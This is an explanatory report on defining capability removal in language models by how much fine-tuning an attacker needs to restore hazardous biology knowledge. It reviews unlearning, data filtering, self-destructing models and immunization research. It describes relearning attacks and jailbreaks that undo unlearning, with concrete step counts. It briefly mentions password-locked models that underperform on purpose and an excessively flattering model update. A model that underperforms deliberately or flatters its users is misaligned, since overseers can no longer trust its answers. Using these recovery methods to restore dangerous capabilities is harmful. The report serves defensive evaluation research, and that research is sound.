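# Defining capability removal by what it costs an attacker to restore

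## Hidden and removed capabilities

In AI safety, capability removal is the claim that a model can no longer do something, not just that it declines to do it or fails to show that it can. Developers make this claim mostly about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They either train the knowledge out of a finished model (unlearning) or keep text on the subject out of its training data (data filtering). The claim is hard to check because a model that lacks the knowledge can give the same wrong answers as one that stores it but can't retrieve it. One family of proposals therefore requires that restoring the capability take about as much work as learning it from scratch.

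### Training and what it costs

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. In pretraining, the long first phase, the developer starts with random weights and trains the model on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. In each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Someone who sets it badly can train for a long time without progress, so a reported attack may have failed for that reason.

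Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, narrower set of text. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix it targets, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so training can run on cheaper hardware. Companies use both methods to adapt models to their own work. An attacker can use either for a relearning attack, which is fine-tuning to bring back a capability that someone removed or suppressed.

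The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the total as six times the parameters, times the batch size, times the number of steps. Batch size times steps is just the number of tokens processed, so the rule shortens to

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six covers a forward and a backward pass through the network, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains: about two operations per parameter to make each prediction, and about four to work out the corrections. Compute also tracks money, a point that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give as one reason for regulators to count it.

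In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which by the same formula takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If an attack of that size restored a capability, the attacker would have used about 0.06 percent as much compute as the developer. The comparison is crude, because pretraining also gave the model grammar, arithmetic and everything else it can do, and finding a fairer one is important.

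### Two routes to a removal claim

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a typical method, which they called CUT. It needs a forget set (for biology, research papers on the dangerous subject) and a retain set (ordinary Wikipedia text). It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes text, and it minimises a sum of two terms:

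loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term is small when the model's activations on dangerous text have moved toward those of a novice. The method finds that direction by subtracting the model's activations when told it is an expert on some topic from its activations when told it is a novice. The retain term is small when activations on ordinary text stay where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only three neighbouring layers. Most later experiments use RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which replaced CUT and also disturbs activations on harmful prompts in a few layers. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, runs training in reverse to raise the model's error on the unwanted text.

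*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that "unlearning" should refer only to methods whose result approximates a model retrained without the forget set, including the loss of any skill that depended on that data. It classes all other methods as suppression or editing. Common usage is broader and covers any further training meant to remove knowledge from a model.

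Data filtering happens before the model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues first checked every document against a list of telltale terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then judge the rest, but the strictest version skipped this step and dropped them all. The filtering took less than one percent of the compute used for training.

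Filters miss some harmful text, though. Models may also be able to piece dangerous capabilities together from harmless-looking text, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question. A filtered model therefore needs testing as much as an unlearned one does. Filtering also removes only stored knowledge, so a filtered model can still answer from a textbook passage that the user pastes into the prompt.

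Researchers on both routes mostly use the same test, WMDP-bio, which is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark from Li and colleagues. It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions by the count in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. Publishing dangerous facts would have helped the people the benchmark is meant to stop, so the experts who wrote it asked instead about precursors, neighbours and components of those facts, such as published research on making viruses more transmissible. To check this substitution, Li and colleagues compared scores on the public set with scores on 122 questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Both before and after unlearning, the two models they tested scored about the same on the two sets.

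The test measures recall of facts, not whether anyone could carry out an attack with the model's help, which may also require laboratory images, software tools and long chains of reasoning. The multiple-choice format also gives away some answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, so a model that climbs from 25 percent into the forties after fine-tuning may have learned test-taking habits and no virology. They therefore built a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a second version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives.

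Li and colleagues also hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. That inference is where the trouble starts.

### Four states behind one wrong answer

Suppose a model gives no useful reply to a question about a dangerous virus. At least four different states could lie behind that.

A model may refuse a request because of its safety training but still have the knowledge to answer it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal, can bring that knowledge out.

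A model may answer wrongly even though its own computation contains the right answer. This can happen unintentionally. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every item on a true-or-false task and so scored exactly 50 percent. The gap between its output scores for YES and NO still ranked the items well (0.887, where 1 is perfect). Researchers have also deliberately trained "password-locked" models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, as stand-ins for models that underperform on purpose.

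The weights may still encode the knowledge even if no prompt or internal measurement tried so far has revealed it.

The knowledge may instead be absent from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define this state exactly. Suppose a model has unlearned a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is truly absent, the weights would be the same had the true answer been the other year, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the unlearned weights U(θ) carry no information about the answer Y. Researchers can't change the true answer to see whether the weights would differ, so in practice they have to use indirect tests.

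| State | Plain question | Jailbreak, password or trigger | Search of the internals | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Declines | Usually answers | Finds the answer | Answers quickly |
| Fails when asked | Wrong answer | Often answers | Finds the answer | Answers quickly |
| Buried | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Finds nothing | Knowledge may return cheaply |
| Absent | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Finds nothing | Someone has to teach it |

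Buried and absent knowledge look alike in every column but the last.

### What a failed search leaves open

Prompting cannot tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, partly because nobody can try every prompt. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak tool on a 34-billion-parameter model. Before unlearning, the tool got the model to answer in under 50 optimisation steps. After unlearning, the model was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They took this as a sign that the unlearning was resilient, but they tested only one question from each of two subjects. Deeb and Roger note that people later broke the unlearning method, RMU, with handwritten jailbreaks, although it had resisted many automated ones.

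*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why failing every test does not show that a model lacks an ability, unless the tester can assume that the model is doing its best. The paper describes any model by the inputs it can and cannot tell apart. A model that draws fine distinctions can ignore some of them and so reproduce every answer of a weaker model, in which case no behavioural test can separate the two. The weaker model cannot imitate the stronger one in the same way, because it must treat inputs it cannot tell apart as the same. Passing a test therefore does show that a model can make the distinctions the test requires. The theorem proves only that such an imitation exists, not that any real model could compute it, and telling inputs apart is only a precondition for a capability.

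Looking inside a model helps when it still holds information that it doesn't output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that a developer can make the output reveal almost nothing about a secret by changing only the final, answer-producing part of the network. The information in the earlier layers survives because it depends only on those layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same effect in a very small network that learned to stop reporting one attribute of its input. The recovery method it examines leaves the early part of the network fixed and changes only one number, the bias on that attribute's output.

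Failing to find a capability in a model does not show that it has been removed. The standard way to look for one is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer of their unlearned models, got accuracy only slightly above chance, and concluded that the unlearning method had done more than mask the information. Mahran shows that this conclusion does not follow. The model's internal states must differ if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, but they may also differ when the readings are the same, in a way the probe does not detect. This half of the theory does not assume that the model is scheming.

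A simpler problem is that probes measure activations, while the knowledge is stored in the weights. CUT alters three layers and leaves the others unchanged. Any facts stored in the later layers are still there, but those layers no longer receive the signals that used to retrieve them. Deeb and Roger argue that linear probes are too weak to detect everything the weights hold, and they cite RMU as an example because probes fail on it but jailbreaks still work.

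Better tests shift the line between hidden and removed capabilities but do not eliminate it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. The method records a model's activations at each option of a multiple-choice question and scores them along a direction that separates right options from wrong ones. Across eight models instructed to answer falsely, it identified the concealed answer with 70 to 87 percent accuracy, against 28 to 40 percent on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. It can therefore distinguish concealed knowledge from missing knowledge. On unlearned models, the reading fell to the level found for missing knowledge. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the unlearned knowledge back, but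 counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, a criterion that treats buried knowledge as absent.

### Asking what recovery costs

The last column of the table suggests a different approach, which is to try to restore the capability and record the resources used. The recovery cost is the least data, training steps, compute or money an attacker needs to return the capability to a stated level. Recovery takes much less when the model still has the knowledge in hidden form than when it has to learn it.

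The cost of recovering a capability is hard to interpret without a comparison. Deeb and Roger raise this problem with earlier work on relearning time, where the number of steps needed to restore accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the capability was hidden or removed. The cost ratio provides a comparison by dividing the recovery cost by the cost of gaining the same capability from a stated baseline. The baseline might be a comparable model pretrained without the material (a filtered baseline) or one that starts from random weights (a random-start baseline). A ratio near one means that the old knowledge gives the attacker no head start, and a ratio near zero means that most of it was still in the model. The formal definitions differ over which baseline to use, how close to one the ratio must be, and what the attacker may train on. The choice of training data matters because a few related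 facts can sometimes bring back others that weren't in the training data.

Deeb and Roger further object that some methods aim specifically at making fine-tuning slow, so knowledge might take a lot of effort to recover even though all of it is still in the model. This is a valid criticism of using relearning time to measure information. It matters much less for misuse, because an attacker gains nothing from the hidden knowledge if recovering it takes as much effort as learning the subject from scratch. But that has to be true for the easiest attack anyone can devise, including attacks the developer never tried.

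Whether a capability has been removed or only hidden matters more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, than for models a company runs on its own servers. A company that hosts its model can accept one that merely refuses, because it can watch for abuse, block accounts and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it turned out to be excessively flattering. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once the model has been downloaded. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote, but could not withdraw the copies already made. Anyone with a copy can switch off external filters and fine-tune the model in private for as long as they can afford to.

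Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models behind a company's interface, and they acknowledged that CUT does not prevent relearning once the weights are public. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judged that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the material. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves this. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so developers "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". A cost ratio measures how onerous that fine-tuning is relative to a stated baseline.

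## Definitions that set the bar at learning from scratch

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) defined the goal as a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", but still useful for other work. They called the approach task blocking and the resulting models self-destructing. Later proposals share this aim but measure the attacker's work against different baselines, so the same model can meet one definition and fail another.

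### The attacker's option of starting over

Henderson and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights, has a particular harmful task in mind, and searches a family F of adaptation procedures for the one that works best. F might contain ordinary fine-tuning at many learning rates and batch sizes, and its size roughly represents the attacker's resources. They give two formulas because an attacker may be short of data or compute.

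The first is for scarce data:

data advantage(n) = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

Both scores come from the same n training examples and the same budget for trying out settings. "Best" is the highest score that any procedure in F reaches. An ideal self-destructing model has an advantage of zero or less, averaged over the values of n. But a model that helps a lot at 50 examples and hurts at 5,000 could average zero, and someone with 50 examples would still gain from it. It is safer to require the condition at each n separately.

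With plentiful data the formula stops being informative. Even random weights can then learn the task, and the advantage shrinks towards zero for a model with no protection at all. What a pretrained model still saves the attacker is computing, which the second formula measures:

compute advantage(p) = cost of reaching score p from random weights − cost of reaching score p from the released model

Cost here can mean FLOP, training steps, settings tried or elapsed hours, and the goal is again zero or less. Henderson and colleagues defined this regime but did not test it, so their evidence covers only data.

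Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates the attack. An inner loop fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. An outer loop then adjusts the model's starting weights so that error on the harmful task stays high throughout those steps while error on a desired task stays low. On a yes-or-no task, the method also has to prevent the model from raising its error by swapping the two labels, because an attacker could swap them back.

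Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a dataset of professional biographies. They wanted the model to be able to learn to identify a person's profession but not their gender. After 50,000 steps of protective training, they ran an automated search that tried 50 fine-tuning configurations per attack, with up to 1,000 steps each, and repeated the search with six random seeds. They also let the attacker tune its settings on the full evaluation set, which few real attackers could do. The protected model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights did, at every dataset size. Fine-tuning an ordinary BERT-tiny on professions did not give this protection, and neither did an older method that removes gender information from the model's internal representation without simulating any fine-tuning. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning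 during protective training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The protected model also learned professions from few examples better than BERT-tiny did, but the comparison favors it because its protective training had included that task.

Meeting a from-scratch standard shows that a model doesn't help the attacker, but this means little if the task is easy to learn from scratch. In the original biographies, a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from just 10 examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage to lose. Nearly any model would have come close to passing on that text. Henderson and colleagues had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task hard enough to study.

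Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, set the same bar for image models. Their goal, which they call non-fine-tunable learning, is that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task should take as much effort as training from scratch, or more. But the problem they actually solve contains no such comparison:

maximise: average loss on the restricted task after simulated fine-tuning

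subject to: loss on the original task rises by less than λ

They then replace the constraint with a penalty, which makes the problem easier to optimise. Training from scratch appears only as a baseline in the experiments, so a model could do very well on this objective and still save an attacker work compared with starting from scratch. The average is also a problem because it covers a range of fine-tuning strategies, and an attacker needs only the best one.

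In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNette photographs and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to another image dataset, CIFAR-10. Each attack ran for 20 passes through the data, or 5,000 steps. Fine-tuning all the weights of the original model gave about 85 percent accuracy, and training from scratch gave 62.7 percent. The protected model reached at most 15.2 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes, so by this measure it was a much worse starting point than random weights. Its accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6 to 96.2 percent.

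Those attacks used one optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into weight updates. When Deng and colleagues tried three others, the protected model's accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so they ran each for 30 more. Two of the three reached 75.6 and 78.8 percent, about 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, at roughly ten times the effort. One of the two was Adam, which the defence had rehearsed against, but those rehearsals lasted 50 steps and this attack lasted about 12,500.

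Whether the model met the from-scratch standard depends on what the comparison holds fixed. It met the standard at 5,000 steps with the default optimiser, but probably not for an attacker who needs 75 percent accuracy and has only this dataset, because training from scratch seems to level off well below that. The extra effort gives this attacker accuracy they couldn't otherwise get. Deng and colleagues class such an outcome, better than scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original, as a partial success for the attacker.

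### A budget in place of a baseline

Another approach drops the comparison with scratch and asks only whether the attacker can afford the attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune a model but could not pay to train a large language model from nothing. It leaves richer attackers to controls on computing hardware. The defender chooses a measure of harm and a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept. Write harm(t) for the model's score after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. The paper then defines two grades of resistance:

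strong resistance: harm(t) ≤ φ for every t, however large

weak resistance: harm(t) ≤ φ for every t up to some t_max, which should exceed the attacker's budget

An attacker who has unlimited steps and can change an open-weight model's weights in any way could replace them with random numbers and train from there. Strong resistance is therefore possible only for skills that the architecture cannot learn. The paper suggests cryptographic schemes that stop unauthorised people from changing the weights. Weak resistance is the practical target, and it expresses a safety claim as a number of steps. The natural upper limit for t_max is the number of steps needed to train from scratch. A model that reached this limit would withstand every attacker the paper considers.

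The strictness of the definition then depends on φ. The paper recommends setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser option requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper mentions this as a first research goal for difficult datasets but doesn't count it as a defence.

Resistance alone is easy to achieve by ruining the model, so the paper adds further conditions:

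- **Stability.** The immunized model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It should also be no easier to jailbreak.
- **Generalization.** A defence built with one set of harmful examples must also hold against examples the defender never saw. In the easier version both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. In the harder one the attacker trains on a different kind of harm.
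- **Trainability.** Honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks, reaching about the same performance in about the same number of steps as before.

Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from this attack. The paper includes it because many people with no bad intentions will want to break a defence that blocks all fine-tuning, and they may publish how.

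Defences trained against simulated attacks are most vulnerable to attacks they weren't trained on. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a more varied set might give wider protection. The immunization paper also recommends that evaluators try attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and test learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it.

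### Difficulty measured by curvature

Counting steps means running attacks. A third kind of definition tries to read the difficulty off the shape of the problem. The loss on a task is like a landscape over the model's weights, and training walks downhill. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the landscape curves in each direction. Its condition number κ is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. In a long narrow valley κ is large. The step size has to be small enough for the steep walls, so progress along the valley floor is slow. For well-behaved problems a textbook result bounds how far the weights remain from the best solution:

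squared distance after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

The bound falls to one percent of its starting value after 44 steps when κ = 10, and after about 4,600 steps when κ = 1,000.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build a definition on this quantity. They split a model into a feature extractor, which transforms the input, and a classifier on top, and they let the attacker train only a new linear classifier on the released features. A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

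κ(harmful task, released features) ≫ κ(harmful task, raw inputs)

κ(original task, released features) ≤ κ(original task, raw inputs)

best loss on the original task with released features ≈ best loss achievable

The raw inputs represent starting from scratch because they are what an attacker would have without the model. To score a method, Zheng and colleagues divide the factor by which the features worsen the harmful task's condition number by the corresponding factor for the original task. On a house-price dataset, with predicting sale prices as the "harmful" task and predicting lot sizes as the original one, their method had factors of 18.9 and 0.053, for a score of about 356. A cruder method that targeted only the harmful task worsened its condition number more, by a factor of 90, but also worsened the original task's by a factor of 72, so it scored 1.2.

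The definition covers a narrow situation. The theory assumes a linear feature extractor that does not reduce the size of its input, and an attacker who leaves that extractor unchanged. If the extractor is invertible, anyone with the weights can undo it with a matrix inverse. They can also train on the raw inputs, which they already have. Useful immunization is also impossible when the two datasets vary most strongly along the same directions, because whatever slows training on one task also slows it on the other.

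For deep networks, Zheng and colleagues compare the immunized network with the same network before immunization, rather than with the raw inputs. With photographs of cars as the harmful task, the condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 in one network, whose accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 percent. In a second network it rose by a factor of 7.9, and accuracy went up slightly. These results show that immunization made the attacker's problem harder, but not that it is harder than learning from scratch.

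A large condition number also doesn't guarantee a slow attack. The textbook result is only an upper bound on the remaining distance to the solution, so training can be faster than the bound implies. On a quadratic loss, if the released weights are off only in the steepest direction, one gradient step of the right size reaches the solution whatever the value of κ. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and call a large condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow fine-tuning. They also require the harmful loss to be nearly flat around the released weights, and they derive lower bounds on the remaining loss that depend on both conditions.

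### One general form

These definitions differ mostly in what they leave unstated. Written out in full, the recovery cost needs an attack family and two thresholds:

recovery cost of model M = the least cost, over every attack in the family, of bringing M to capability score s while its general usefulness stays at or above u

The cost ratio is this figure for the released model divided by the same figure for the baseline. A removal claim is that the ratio is at least some stated value r and that the released model has lost no more than a stated amount of its usefulness. A claim that leaves out the success threshold, the attack family, the unit of cost or the baseline can't be checked, because sympathetic and hostile readers will supply the missing detail differently.

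Earlier work on image classifiers already used this ratio. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes that work's Anamnesis Index, which compares how long an unlearned model and a model retrained without the data each take to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. In this report's terms, the index is a cost ratio with a filtered baseline.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the numerator most carefully. For a single attack, they count the steps until the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a threshold ε, and set the count to infinity if it never does. For a family of attacks, they take the smallest such count. A lower bound on the count is "attack-relative" if it holds for one attack and robust if it holds for every attack in a larger family. They count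 only fine-tuning steps, so a claim about compute has to add the compute used for anything the attacker does to the weights beforehand. For capability claims, it seems wise to make s a score on separate questions, because loss on the attacker's own data can fall when the model memorises it.

Taking the minimum over attacks makes a large difference. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. At the lowest learning rate they tried, 510 steps raised its WMDP-bio score from 26 to 56 percent, while at the highest listed, about 23 steps raised it to 65 percent. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate would have overestimated the number of steps needed to restore the capability by a factor of more than 20.

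Researchers have to tune the baseline in the denominator as carefully as the attack on the released model. If they tune only the attack, the baseline appears to need more resources than it does, and the ratio comes out too low. Tuning only the baseline makes the ratio too high, which favours the developer. Henderson and colleagues avoid both errors by giving the attack and the baseline the same search budget.

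With a random-start baseline of the same architecture, the true ratio can exceed one only by the trivial work of a reset, because an attacker who finds the released weights obstructive can overwrite them with random numbers and train from scratch. Deng and colleagues call training from scratch the attacker's worst case. So when an experiment finds that a protected model is harder to train than random weights, as theirs did at 5,000 steps, the attack family is missing an obvious attack, which is to reset the weights. The family should also include partial resets. Henderson and colleagues concede that an attacker could reset parts of a network to escape the trap, but argue that this throws away some of the expensive pretraining. With a filtered baseline, the ratio has no such cap, because the attacker may not have a filtered model to switch to.

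The usefulness condition on the released model prevents a developer from passing the test by destroying the model. Replacing every weight with a random number would make the recovery cost equal to the random-start cost. The ratio would be exactly one, so the model would pass the strictest test available while producing gibberish. The matching condition on the attacker's result, the u in the formula, prevents the recovery cost from being understated. An attack that gets the model to answer virology questions but leaves it unable to write a sentence hasn't given the attacker much, so it shouldn't count as a success.

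### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants a language model to reach the passing score on a biology test. In this invented example, the best known attack takes 20 steps from the original model, 500 after unlearning, 5,000 from a model pretrained on filtered data, and 150,000 from random weights. All four starting points share one architecture, and the first three are equally useful for other work. Each step uses eight new training examples and costs the same.

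| Standard | Comparison | Does the unlearned model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder than the original model | 500 ÷ 20 = 25 | Yes |
| Weak resistance | 500 steps against the attacker's budget | Only for budgets under 500 steps |
| Strong resistance | 500 steps against an unlimited budget | No |
| Filtered baseline (Anamnesis Index) | 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1 | No |
| Random-start baseline (task blocking by compute, and SOPHON's stated goal) | 500 ÷ 150,000 = 0.0033 | No |

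Given the same 500 steps, the developer could truthfully say that unlearning made the attack 25 times harder, and a critic could truthfully say that the attacker still starts 90 percent of the way from a model that never saw the material to one that has the capability.

Under weak resistance, unlearning stops only attackers with budgets of 20 to 499 steps, since those with smaller budgets would have failed anyway and those with larger ones still succeed. Whether this protection matters depends on whether anyone willing to run 20 steps would be unwilling to run 500, which the definition can't determine. The range also shrinks if someone finds a better attack. If a new learning rate cut the 500 steps to 100, the ratio to the filtered baseline would drop from 0.1 to 0.02, and attackers with budgets of 100 to 499 steps would also succeed.

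Under the data version of task blocking, the model here oddly passes, then fails, then passes again as the attacker gets more examples. Suppose an attack scores one if it reaches the passing mark and zero if it doesn't. With fewer than 4,000 examples, an attacker fails from both the unlearned model and random weights, so the data advantage is zero and the model passes. From 4,000 examples up to 1.2 million, only the attacker using the unlearned model succeeds, so the model fails. Above that, both succeed and the advantage is zero again, so the model passes because the attacker no longer needs it. The compute formula is meant to cover this last case.

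The compute formula has a weakness of its own, because Henderson and colleagues wrote it as a difference. It gives savings of 149,980 steps for the original model, 149,500 for the unlearned one and 145,000 for the filtered one. These figures are nearly identical, although the filtered model takes 250 times as long to attack as the original. Dividing instead of subtracting makes the differences clear, giving 0.00013, 0.0033 and 0.033.

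Step counts can't show whether the unlearned model meets the condition-number definition, which depends on the curvature of the harmful task on the model's features. The definition's two versions would probably give different results, however. For deep networks, Zheng and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the original, and it is much harder to attack than the original. Their formal definition compares it with starting from no model at all, and attacking it is far easier than that.

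The filtered model also fails the random-start test, by a factor of 30, even though it contains no knowledge of the subject to recover. (Its 5,000 steps are an invented figure, but O'Brien and colleagues report that real filtered models resisted up to 10,000.) It fails because it has already been trained on English and ordinary biology, which saves an attacker most of the work. Any useful language model has the same head start. To pass against random weights, the unlearned model would have to be 30 times harder to train on the material than a model that had never seen it.

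To pass, a model would therefore have to resist being taught, even things it never knew. Henderson and colleagues intended this from the start, since a task can be blocked whether or not the model has already learned it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes this an explicit goal and examines whether new data can give a released model a capability that the original never had. With a filtered baseline, the model only has to be no easier to teach than one that never saw the material, which is all that "removal" ordinarily means.

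## Three meanings of "from scratch" and what each costs

People use "from scratch" to describe three options for an attacker who gives up on a released model. The attacker can start from random weights and pay for all of pretraining. They can start from a comparable model whose developer left out the dangerous material, and pay only to teach it that material. Or they can download the best other model available, which may already have the capability. For research models with a few billion parameters, these options cost between nothing and about $60,000.

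Measuring the cost of the first two options requires matched pairs of models, one trained with the material and one without, and a record of what it costs to close the capability gap between them.

### A language model that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues built such pairs at 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered with a list of 6,178 telltale terms that a language model had picked out of about 15,000 papers on dangerous biology. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but more than half of what it caught was harmless. The strictest filter dropped everything the list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase with more science and instruction text. A weaker filter used the classifier to put harmless documents back in the final phase, so only 5 percent were dropped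 there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of the permitted text.

| Model | WMDP-bio, harder subset | WMDP-bio, options hidden | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25 percent whether the answer options are shown or hidden. With the options hidden, the strictly filtered model does no better than guessing, and its general scores hardly change. With the options shown, it still gets 35 percent, so either the filter missed some knowledge or the model learned test-taking habits. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had only made a model worse at multiple choice. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models nearly 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, screened to exclude dangerous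 biology. Both models gained about two points, and the gap remained. However, the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing with the options shown and 11 with them hidden, so filtering did not have much knowledge to remove.

The attack trained the models on two passes through 24,453 papers on the dangerous subjects, about 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adapters, and reported the average, which favours the defence. They describe the filtered models as resisting throughout and holding out more than ten times longer than models protected after training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to push the model's activations on harmful text away from their original values. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but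 left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This result would be expected if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge the model still held, while filtering had prevented the model from learning it.

The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used 0.055 percent as many tokens as pretraining. If the models were still resistant at the end, recovery by those procedures takes more training than that, by an unknown amount. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead cite the same 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. The disagreement matters less because O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little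 extra expense.

### Teaching viral proteins to a filtered model

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, continued their own attacks until the capability came back. They used protein language models, which treat a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid, and learn by filling in hidden letters. They copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used open model family, and trained models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 315 billion tokens from a public collection of about 50 million sequences.

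The filters formed a nested series:

| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

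The team used two narrower tiers, pathogens of concern and influenza A, only for testing. At 3 billion parameters, it had the resources to train only the unfiltered model and the models for tiers 0 and 1.

Filtering did more damage to larger models. Removing all viral proteins raised the error on held-out viral sequences by 0.006 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 nats at 3 billion. The largest model also got worse at ranking mutations by their measured effect on viral proteins. Its average correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124, while models of 150 million parameters or fewer showed no significant drop. Error on other proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' error.

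About 78 percent of the added error at 3 billion parameters came from one viral family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Mutation scores barely changed for the family that includes influenza. A developer who announced that viral capability was gone would have been roughly right about retroviruses but wrong about the influenza family.

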